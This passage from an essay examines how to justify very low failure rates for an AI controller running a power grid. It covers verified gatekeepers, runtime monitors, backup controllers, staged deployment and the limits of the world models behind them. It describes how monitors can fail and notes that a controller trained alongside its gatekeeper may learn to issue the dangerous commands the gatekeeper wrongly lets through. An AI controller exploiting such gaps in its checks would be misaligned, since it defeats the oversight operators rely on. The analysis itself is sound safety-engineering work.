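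Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that nobody may simply multiply the failure rates of two programs, since some inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a multiplication that is valid. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The pair then fails on a random demand with probability at most

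p_A × p_B.

If the simple channel is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that it fails whenever the complex channel does. The pair can therefore fail on a given demand only if the complex channel fails on that demand and the simple channel is imperfect.

The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once p_A is known, learning that the simple channel has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that the complex channel will fail on a given demand. But if the simple channel actually fails on a particular demand, that is evidence that the complex channel will fail too, because it suggests that the demand is a hard one.

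An assessor doesn't know p_A or p_B exactly, and one discovery can change both estimates. If the complex channel fails because its designers misread the safety requirements, the designers of the simple channel may have misread them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assign a probability C to causes common to both channels and assume that the system certainly fails in that case. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. With 10^-5 for common causes, 10^-3 for failure of the complex channel and 10^-2 for imperfection in the simple one, the result is about 2 × 10^-5. Half of that comes from C and would remain even if either channel were improved. British nuclear regulators recommend claiming no less than 10^-5 for common causes.

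They also report a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that needs no assumption of independence. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that p_A is below 10^-4, and 90 percent sure that p_B is below 10^-4, can be 85 percent sure that the pair fails less than once in a hundred million demands. That leaves a 15 percent doubt, which is a lot for a power grid.

The company could try to copy this arrangement, with the AI controller as the complex channel and a verified gatekeeper as the simple one. The gatekeeper would be a small program that checks each command against the world model and replaces any command it cannot show to be safe with a cautious default. If the gatekeeper has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the controller can be allowed up to 10^-6 dangerous commands per hour, and showing that it stays within this limit by the 3/n rule takes about 340 years. If the chance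 is one in 10,000, the limit rises to 10^-4 per hour, and a trial of three and a half years is enough. The trial is also safer than a direct test, because the gatekeeper will probably block the dangerous commands while engineers count them.

For this to work, "perfect" has to mean that the gatekeeper never lets a dangerous command through on the real grid. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a valid proof is not enough, because the specification behind it may be wrong. p_B therefore includes doubt about the world model, which a short, elegant gatekeeper does not remove.

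They describe an incident of this kind on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast. The reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were struggling to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had assumed that an airliner would never roll that fast.

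Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong concept for how well a monitored quantity represents the real danger, because it may represent the danger well in one situation and badly in another. If the gatekeeper's world model is accurate in ordinary weather but wrong in ice storms, and the controller is also at its worst in ice storms, the company can't multiply the controller's failure rate by the model's rate of error. It can multiply only by the probability that the model has any dangerous error at all, which is larger and harder to reduce. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the result to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect", which may suit a gatekeeper whose proof allows a small remaining risk.

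The multiplication assumes that a fault in the gatekeeper has no effect on how often the controller issues dangerous commands. Training can break this assumption for an AI controller, a problem that a reactor's protection system does not have. If developers trained the controller with the gatekeeper in place, the training may have rewarded commands that the gatekeeper wrongly allows. The controller would then issue dangerous commands most often in the situations where the gatekeeper fails to block them. The company could reduce this risk by training the two separately and measuring p_A with the final version of both, but the measurement would no longer be valid if the controller kept learning during operation.

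Finally, the gatekeeper needs a safe default to fall back on. A reactor can shut down, but cutting off a region's electricity is the harm the company wants to avoid. Every false alarm switches control of the grid to the default, so the default has to be able to run the grid.

### A proof that promises 10^-9

Suppose the verifier proves a collapse rate of at most 10^-9 per hour, ten times lower than the company needs. By the formula from Ord and colleagues, the total risk is roughly this bound plus the probability that the argument is flawed multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed.

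Assessors usually have little idea what value to give the last factor, but the worst-case calculation bounds the whole product. With a 1 percent chance that the model is unsound and 10,000 failure-free hours, a flaw contributes up to 3.7 × 10^-7 per hour. At that limit, the proven 10^-9 is less than 0.3 percent of the total, so improving the proof to 10^-12 would change almost nothing. The company would need about 420 years without a collapse to bring the limit on the flaw's contribution down to 10^-9.

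Even a careful argument can be wrong. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists estimated the risk that it would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than 2 × 10^-9 per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the stated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The physicists had reasoned partly from the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would have been alive to observe anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was below 10^-12, so the flaw was harmless.

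In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb's designers knew the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one isotope, lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A machine-checked proof based on the same model would have confirmed the calculation despite the omission.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the law. It discusses a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider at less than 10^-40. The article argues that a court should ask how likely the estimate is to be wrong, because the chance of an error is far greater than 10^-40.

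Doubt about the argument behind a risk estimate below 10^-9 is mainly a reason to raise the estimate, because the risk has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. With a moderate estimate, the same doubt could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues also allow for errors in their own reasoning. In their main example, a reported risk of 10^-9 should still become about 10^-7 even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong.

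Their point implies that once the stated bound is low enough, the quality of the argument is what needs improving. Some small probabilities can still be believable, and they don't claim otherwise.

### Independent arguments

One way to raise q is to add a second argument that would be enough on its own. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. That would raise q from 0.99 to 0.9999 and shorten the trial needed for 10^-8 from 42 years to five months.

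The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, each needed only if the ones before it failed. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. A black hole that did not evaporate would be dangerous only if it could also shed its electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. If both conclusions were wrong, black holes produced by cosmic rays should already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, but astronomers still observe these stars.

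For the grid, a second argument should not depend on the same world model. It might rest on protective relays that limit the damage whatever the controller does, or on a cap on how much power the controller can move in a minute. A second model of the same grid, built by another team, is likely to help less, because separate teams still make some of the same mistakes. If one flaw in ten is common to both arguments, the trial takes about four and a half years instead of five months.

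### How often similar arguments have failed

The argument now depends on how the company justifies q. An expert's impression is weak support. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Nobody has had that kind of practice with world models for power grids.

Confidence also falls as an argument gets longer. If the model's soundness depends on twenty separate assumptions, and the assessor is 99 percent sure of each, then the assessor can be only 82 percent sure that all of them hold, assuming they are independent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found this problem in an argument that an AI system would not help with cyberattacks. It concludes that even 95 percent confidence would be very hard to reach, and might be far too low for a high-risk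 system. At q = 0.95, the grid company would need more than 200 years without a collapse.

A better basis for q is the record of earlier arguments of the same kind. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using either a series of similar products from the same organisation that turned out to have no dangerous faults, or data on the share of faults a verification method usually catches. By the 3/n rule, if 300 earlier grid models had been built and checked in the same way and all were sound, we would have 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of such models are unsound. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 sound models. Both numbers are large, but far smaller than 300 million failure-free hours.

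No such collection exists for grids. The nearest comparison is verified software, where most of the well-known early systems had some fault outside the proved code. Not all of those faults were dangerous, but they make it hard to defend 99 percent for the first world model of its kind. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment before operation can be, even in industries with thorough and costly procedures. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to test whether confidence of this kind leads to correct predictions.

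A further problem, which Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge, is that nobody can be certain a past product was free of faults, only that it ran for a long time without showing any. Suppose all 300 earlier models had each guided a grid for ten years without a collapse. By the 3/n rule, those roughly 26 million hours would exclude only average collapse rates above about 10^-7 per hour, eleven times the company's limit. Some of the models could still be unsound in ways that cause a collapse once in several thousand years.

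The record would be much more informative if unsound models produced small, harmless errors before serious failures. A power line that runs hotter than the model allows refutes the model as surely as a blackout does, and engineers could observe this during normal operation if someone were comparing the line's temperature with the model.

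## Monitoring the world model during operation

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes making this comparison continuously. A runtime monitor checks whether observations still fit the world model, and if they don't, a simpler, more cautious backup controller takes over. She suggests this as a safeguard for the table-tennis robot's approximate model of the bat. The company could then tolerate some dangerous errors in its model, provided the monitor detects each one early enough for the backup to deal with it.

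### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Engineers who write a monitor by hand might leave out a check that the safety proof depends on. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive the checks from the verified model instead.

Their main example is a water tank that must never overflow. Let x be the current level, m the highest safe level, and T the longest time between two decisions by the controller. In the model, the controller may choose any flow f between −1 litre per second (draining the tank) and (m − x)/T. The level then changes at the rate f, so it cannot pass m before the next decision.

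The monitor takes each pair of successive readings, x and then x⁺ after t seconds, and checks whether the model could have produced them. For the tank, this means checking that

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T, x⁺ = x + ft, 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and neither x nor x⁺ is negative.

A theorem prover derives these conditions before the tank goes into use and proves that the model allows any step that meets them. During operation, a computer only has to put numbers into a few formulas.

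Suppose the safe limit is 100 litres, the tank holds 95, and the controller decides every 10 seconds, so it may add at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.4, the tank should hold 99 litres ten seconds later. If it holds 99.8 instead, more water is arriving than the model allows. The tank has not overflowed, but the proof no longer applies, so the backup should take over. A monitor that checked only whether the level had passed 100 litres would raise the alarm too late.

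With real sensors and valves, an exact equation would cause constant false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build tolerances into the model. If the real flow can differ from the chosen flow by up to 0.1 litres per second, a reading of 99.8 is acceptable. But at 95 litres, the controller may now choose at most 0.4 litres per second, because the real flow might be 0.5. ModelPlex checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces any that could cause an overflow, given the tolerance.

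The guarantee for the next ten seconds holds only if that tolerance is large enough. A burst pipe that added 2 litres per second would fill the remaining space in two and a half seconds, possibly before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no safety guarantee is possible without some limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. The grid company would therefore still have to justify a weaker claim about the world, that the grid never departs from the model by more than a stated amount between two readings.

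### Is monitoring pointless if there is a guarantee?

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But according to the post, the guarantees concern a model, and a monitor is a further defence in case the model differs from the world.

The main theorem in ModelPlex states that if the system started in a safe state and every pair of readings so far has passed the check, the system is safe now. The guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks the condition. Hatfield-Dodds's remark is still a fair criticism of anyone who presents the guarantee as unconditional. The theorem covers only the steps the monitor has already checked, and safety during the next step depends on the assumed limit on model error.

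### Keeping a way back

A backup controller helps only if it takes over while it can still recover the system. The simplex architecture is a standard design for this. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, but a decision module hands control to a verified baseline controller before the system can enter a state from which the baseline controller could not recover it. According to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors serve a similar purpose but check compliance with the whole model, not only the safety of the commands.

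Verifying even the baseline controller can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. Their decision module always stores a backup plan, a list of commands that it has already found safe. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a plan that starts with this command and then brings the system to safety.
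3. The decision module checks the plan against a model of the system. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
4. The module issues the first command of the plan it now holds.
5. The system moves to its next state.

The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. The system therefore stays safe in the model, whatever either controller proposes.

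Ammann cites this architecture in reply to the objection that guarantees will be possible only over short periods. The advanced controller needs to be verified only for the next couple of steps, as long as the backup could still recover the system afterwards. But the backup must then keep the system safe indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues accept a plan only if the system would stay safe while repeating the plan's last command for ever. A car can meet this condition by parking at the roadside.

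They tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards each other across a circle, which were required to stay 1,500 feet apart. The baseline controller was an existing collision-avoidance system, designed for two aircraft and compressed into neural networks. With three aircraft, the baseline controller on its own let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while the black-box architecture kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest distance under the architecture was 1,500.5 feet.

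These results are impressive for unverified controllers. But the decision module checked its plans against the same model that simulated the flights, so the tests did not measure the effect of model error. The model also leaves out fuel, which is a clear omission. The first backup plan has every aircraft circle forever, which is safe only if fuel is ignored.

### How monitoring changes the calculation

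By the (1 − ε)^n formula, a model is more likely to hold for ten minutes than for a year. But verifying the controller for ten minutes at a time doesn't reduce the number of model errors that occur over a year.

A short horizon helps partly because each period starts from fresh measurements, so the slack in the pessimistic battery model no longer adds up over many hours. It also gives the company a chance to respond to an error before it causes harm.

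Let h be the rate of harmful model errors, meaning those that would cause a collapse if nothing intervened. Let c be the probability that the monitor or the backup fails, given such an error. Model errors then cause collapses at a rate of

h × c.

To keep this below 10^-8 per hour, the company can accept a higher h if it can show that c is low. The table uses the 3/n rule for both:

| Chance that the monitor or backup fails (c) | Harmful errors allowed per hour (h) | Operation without a harmful error | Test errors handled without a failure |
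|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no monitor) | 10^-8 | 34,000 years | none |
| 1 in 10 | 10^-7 | 3,400 years | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 10^-6 | 340 years | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^-4 | 3.4 years | 30,000 |

The last row is achievable if engineers can introduce artificial errors on a test bench and check whether the monitor and backup handle them. Each of the two figures would hold with 95 percent confidence, so the company could be at least 90 percent confident in both.

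Measuring h is hard because after an alarm nobody knows whether the grid would have collapsed without the backup. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem for self-driving cars. If a monitor applies the brakes and nothing bad happens, braking may not have been necessary. Assessors need another model to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. The company could avoid this by counting every alarm as a harmful error, but it would then need 3.4 years without an alarm.

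It is also hard to know whether the artificial errors resemble the real ones. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, argue that monitors do not make it easier to demonstrate statistically that mass-market self-driving cars are safe, because nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the particular car. For the grid, c similarly depends on which errors a controller triggers, so the company would need a new estimate for every new controller.

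### A faulty sensor

The multiplication is valid only if c is the chance of failure given a harmful error. Suppose the controller and the monitor both read a power line's temperature from the same sensor, which sticks at 60°C. The controller keeps increasing the current, and the line overheats and sags, but the monitor still reads a safe temperature.

If the company tests the monitor with working sensors, it may find that the monitor misses only one error in 10,000. With h at 10^-4 per hour, the collapse rate then appears to meet the limit of 10^-8 per hour. But if a stuck sensor causes 1 percent of harmful errors and the monitor misses all of those, c is about 0.0101 rather than 0.0001, and the collapse rate is about 10^-6 per hour, a hundred times the limit. Littlewood and Rushby's result doesn't lower this rate, because it allows multiplication by the probability that a monitor has any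 dangerous fault, which is 1 for this monitor.

A second instrument that measures the sag directly would remove this shared cause, though there may be others.

### Errors that a monitor cannot catch

A monitor derived from a model checks only the quantities in the model, so if the model omits the trees under a power line, the monitor does too. Even a quantity in the model may be impossible to measure. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to such cases, for example when a wheel slips and the vehicle does not move as commanded. The monitor has to infer the disturbance from its effects on what sensors can measure. But some hidden faults have no effects until it is too late. For example, a failed protective relay may behave like a working one until it should disconnect a line.

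Some errors cause harm faster than the backup can respond. If the last stage of a blackout takes a few seconds, a monitor that takes readings once a minute will probably miss it. More frequent readings help only if the backup has time to act on them.

Other actions are irreversible. Mitsch and Platzer point out that an ordinary program can stop when it detects a violation, but in a physical system "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". A monitor can discard a bad command before it takes effect, but it can detect an error in the model only from events that have already happened. If a DNA synthesiser makes a virus that its model wrongly classed as harmless, the first observation that contradicts the model may be an infected person.

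The grid also has no safe state in which to stop, so the backup, like the gatekeeper's default, has to be able to run the grid. It has to take over just after the monitor has found that the model is wrong. If the proof that the backup is safe relies on the same faulty part of the model, that proof no longer applies. A better backup would rely on different assumptions, perhaps using the existing control system with larger reserves.

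False alarms are therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance. If the monitor checks the grid every minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, the backup will take over about 53 times a year. At one harmful error per 10,000 hours, there are about 60 false alarms for every real one. If each switch to the backup has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a collapse, false alarms alone use up about 60 percent of the company's limit.

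### Measuring how well monitors work

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that reflect this trade-off. Safety gain is the improvement over the same system without a monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful performance lost when the monitor intervenes. Safety gain can be negative because a monitor that intervenes at the wrong moment can make the system more dangerous.

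*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The paper distinguishes monitors that check whether the aircraft is in the conditions it was designed for, monitors that detect images unlike the training data, and monitors that look for signs that the network is making a mistake. Combining different kinds improved safety by nearly the sum of their separate gains, but it also reduced availability further.

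This suggests that the different kinds catch largely different errors, which is encouraging but also a reason not to rely on novelty alone. As Dario and colleagues explain, a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. A world model may likewise be right about an unusual storm and wrong about an ordinary afternoon. The experiment concerned frequent errors in recognising runways, so it cannot show that a monitor for a power grid would miss only one harmful error in 10,000.

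### Widening deployment in stages

The company can also limit the harm from undetected errors by starting small. Developers of self-driving cars commonly run a few cars first, then expand the fleet if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how quickly the fleet can expand. Their calculation starts from some confidence that the system never fails.

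They call the amount of further operation that the evidence supports the confidence horizon. The table shows the horizon after one year without an accident, for an assessor who wants 95 percent confidence that there will be no accident before the horizon:

| Prior confidence that the system never fails | Horizon for a fleet of constant size | Horizon for a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 years | 17 months |
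| 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 50% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 7% | 2 weeks | 1 week |

The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet because more cars use up the permitted distance sooner. If cars enter service at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. A fleet permitted to drive another five times its past distance can reach six times that distance in total, which takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long as it has already been operating. After one year of operation, the fleet can therefore drive for about another 1.45 years.

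Faster production shortens the horizon further. In one of their examples, the manufacturer quadruples production after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and doesn't recover until year eight. A cautious manufacturer could avoid such a drop by increasing production in smaller steps.

Bishop and colleagues consider the method well suited to a few vehicles doing a simple job in a controlled place, such as trucks in a mine. For cars sold to the public, it suits only the early period. Frequent software updates may invalidate the earlier evidence, and a fleet of millions will eventually have an accident. The argument will then no longer hold, even if the cars are acceptably safe.

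For the grid company, 95 percent confidence is far too low. Even with 99 percent prior confidence in the earlier example, the worst-case chance of a collapse in the second year was 0.25 percent, 25 times what the company tolerates.

A grid controller's task also changes as its share of the supply grows, whereas a thousandth car faces much the same traffic as the first. When the controller runs 1 percent of the supply, the rest of the grid can absorb almost any mistake, so ten years without a collapse would be little evidence of how it would perform with full control. The monitor's records would be better evidence, because they would show how closely the grid's response matched the model each time the controller acted. If the match stayed close as the share rose from 1 to 2 percent, the company would have some grounds for trying 3 percent, but not for jumping to 50 percent.

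## The mixes of evidence that proponents and critics propose

Proponents, critics and safety engineers all recommend some mixture of physical trials, argument and deliberate caution. None of them would give an AI system control of a power grid on the basis of a proof alone, and few would do so after tests alone. They disagree about which parts of this mixture can support a claim as strong as one grid collapse in ten thousand years.

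### Audited models and certified controllers

Dalrymple's original thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme proposed that frontier AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, search for proofs about a controller within that model, and provide the starting point for controllers that are easier to verify. The programme aimed to finish with a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The candidate fields were the electricity grid, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

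Economic value was one criterion. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, also restricts the approach to well-understood fields. This makes an audit more plausible. Engineers can check the equations for a generator against decades of measurements, for example, which nobody could do for a model of public opinion.

Ammann wrote a revised thesis for Dalrymple's programme in May 2026. The programme is developing tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, to help people audit models and specifications. For physical systems, Ammann envisages a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers how the three behave together.

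According to the thesis, it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable. AI could instead search for a certificate, such as a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Checking that the quantity always falls is much easier than finding it. But the check is done within the world model, so it can't reveal whether the real grid behaves differently.

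The programme has also relaxed its demand for caution. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its theory teams the goal of sound over-approximation, which would keep every error on the safe side. But Dalrymple had already widened the original plan to include estimates that are guaranteed to be right only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that developers also use adversarial training. Such an estimate can be too low when the company has to rely on it.

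One example specification in the revised thesis limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. On a grid, doing nothing would cause a blackout, so the company would have to compare the AI controller with its existing control system instead. Nobody has measured how often that system would cause a collapse over ten thousand years.

### What the programme has delivered

In April 2025, nine teams began work on applications. One, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries using AI agents that make local decisions. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), grid operators have not adopted such agents because they lack safety guarantees. The team planned to write rigorous specifications, a graded series of test problems, and software for designing and comparing controllers.

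In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project just before choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme later dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

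By early December 2026, Dalrymple's programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to try to prove security properties of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. In its latest funding call, the programme asks teams to state their assumptions, work in eight-week cycles and let a separate team attack each verified system. This mixture of proof and attack has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

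An attacker can violate assumptions that the proof takes for granted, so these trials test those assumptions. But they measure resistance only to the attacks that people tried, and they don't give a failure rate per hour.

The programme has not announced a certified AI controller running a grid or any other physical system, and it is due to end in late 2027. The physical project furthest along may be one on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and is now working with industrial partners. The programme's stated reasons for changing direction were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, so the change doesn't show that people cannot audit a model of a grid. But it means the most ambitious claim in the original thesis remains untested.

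Other researchers are building safeguards for AI on power grids. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) describes a controller for local networks that uses physical equations to adjust each action until it respects the equipment's limits. The paper derives probabilistic bounds on the controller's safety, and the controller's performance is close to that of a conventional optimiser. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a learned controller makes high-level decisions while a separate shield enforces safety locally. Good average performance makes these controllers useful, but it isn't evidence about events that should happen only once in ten thousand years.

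### Keeping many theories

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper on guaranteed-safe AI, has proposed using many candidate theories of the world instead of one audited model. The system would update the probability of each theory as data arrive, and judge an action by the more pessimistic of the theories still plausible.

The mathematics behind this kind of caution is fairly simple. Suppose the true theory is on the list and starts with probability w. After some data, its probability is

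w × P(data | true theory) / P(data),

where P(data) is the average over all the theories on the list, weighted by their starting probabilities. If the true theory is generating the data, the inverse of that ratio has an expected value of 1 at every stage. A quantity that starts at 1, is never negative and is not expected to grow has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory never falls below δw.

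The company could therefore keep every theory whose probability is at least δw, and block any command that is too dangerous according to at least one of them. As long as the true theory is among those kept, no command that passes exceeds the danger limit. The observations need not be independent, which is an advantage over the 3/n rule. If they are independent, and no other theory on the list makes the same predictions as the true one, the true theory's probability also tends towards 1, and the blocking rule becomes less restrictive.

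Before that, the rule can be very restrictive. In the example of the two transmission lines, suppose one theory holds that the lines fail independently, and a rival, with a starting probability of 1 percent, holds that ice storms bring down both once every ten years. If the company keeps every theory with a probability above one in a million, it must prepare for those storms until it has gone more than 90 years without a double failure.

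The guarantee also depends on the true theory being on the list. Some theories never lose probability, because they agree with all the others about the past and differ only about conditions that have not yet arisen. If one of these predicts that the controller will cause a collapse in the next severe solar storm, the company can either act on that prediction indefinitely or argue that the theory was never plausible. Bengio's approach handles known disagreements better than a single model does, but people still have to decide by argument whether such a theory is plausible.

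### Threat lists and estimates

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who objected that a world model only moves the problem, would begin by asking what could go wrong. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes the properties people want a system to have, its specification, its implementation and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each and the next. With his testing tool, a programmer skips the specification and states something that should always be true, and the tool searches for inputs that make it false.

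Such tests can be very informative for software. A cluster running 100,000 random tests a second would complete about 260 billion in a month. If the tests resembled real use and none failed, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 10^-11 on the failure probability per input. But the company can't run a grid 100,000 times a second, and tests on a simulated grid would rely on the world model again.

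Threat modelling also produces a list of hazards, such as a stuck sensor, an ice storm or a trader who manipulates prices. The team can test the controller against each one or add a safeguard. This is probably the easiest way to find the first fifty problems, but it doesn't estimate the risk from hazards missing from the list. Hatfield-Dodds doesn't claim that it does, and he wants to keep formal verification in the portfolio.

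He also argued in 2024 that even small language models, with a few billion parameters, were far too large for verification tools. The proofs that Claude wrote for 123 software libraries in 2026 show how quickly verification of ordinary programs has advanced, but they don't refute his claim about neural networks. The difficulty of verifying a network directly is one reason proponents put a verified gatekeeper between the network and the world.

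Andrew Dickson would accept much of the same technical work if its advocates did not call the result a guarantee. He thinks it reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates, and notes that engineers usually base such estimates on how similar systems have performed. He expects verification to help make cars and drones safer and to save thousands of lives. But he says that any guarantee about a physical machine would require continuous inspections.

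This dispute is partly about words. A proof that the collapse rate in the model is below 10^-9, combined with a 1 percent doubt about the model, amounts to an estimate for the real grid, and most proponents could accept that description. The substantive disagreement is about how small the doubt can become. Dickson prefers evidence from the record of similar systems. That record gives good figures for common failures, but no similar controller has run a grid long enough to establish a rate near 10^-8.

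### How aircraft earn a very low figure

Aviation regulators already accept calculated hardware failure rates of 10^-9 per flight hour that nobody has demonstrated directly. They don't ask for a failure rate for software, but accept compliance with DO-178C, a standard that requires more thorough development for more critical programs. At the strictest level, developers must trace the code back to requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can affect the result on its own.

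These demands rest on what Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the dependability perspective in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. Under this principle, the people who build and assess a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. A low failure rate is then credible because assessors have examined every known route to disaster.

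Service after certification provides a further check. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300 million hours in 20 years. If a particular catastrophic failure never occurs in that time, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 10^-8 per hour on its rate. Even for a very successful fleet, this bound is ten times too high to confirm a rate of 10^-9, but it is far closer than any test before certification could get.

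Some safety analyses have contained serious mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a program repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The program did what its designers had specified, but Boeing's safety analysis relied on an incorrect model of the pilots, which assumed that they would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

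Aviation's methods would help the grid company less than they help Boeing. The company has one grid instead of thousands of similar aircraft, and it may update its controller every few months. Also, no one understands a large neural network as thoroughly as engineers understand a hydraulic pump.

### Simple guards around a complex system

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assessors cannot place strong trust directly in a large neural network, whether they test it or analyse it. Its developers train it on examples and hope that it will handle similar cases correctly. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they object that people have shifted their attention from using AI safely to making AI itself safe, which they consider backwards.

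Their preferred safeguard uses a much simpler model than the AI system does. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs little more than a radar and equations for how a car slows down. Engineers can provide strong evidence that it works in a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

A guard this simple is crude enough that it may brake hard for a cardboard box and cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a layer between the main driving system and the emergency brake. This middle layer uses machine learning to build its own picture of the road, and might change lanes early because of an object it cannot identify. It only has to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake, and nobody has to show that it makes the car safe.

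This division makes the physical evidence feasible to collect. Suppose a car needs its emergency brake once in 10,000 hours, and the brake fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The resulting crash rate is 10^-8 per hour. Testers could support the first figure with 30,000 hours of driving in which the brake was never needed, and the second with 30,000 successful emergency stops. The stops would have to resemble the situations in which the other two layers fail, which is the hardest part to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse layers generally help, but they say it is difficult to estimate by how much in a particular case.

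In the longer term, they want engineers to be able to trust the main model itself. They suggest a system that uses its model to predict its sensor readings, then corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. If the error is large, a slower and more deliberate process would take over. This resembles a runtime monitor, except that the system also uses the errors to improve the model.

The closest thing a power grid has to emergency braking is automatically disconnecting customers. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and relays cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. In August 2019, a wind farm and a gas-fired power station in Britain failed at almost the same time. Relays disconnected about a million customers, and the rest of the grid kept running.

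### Models that predict and models that explain

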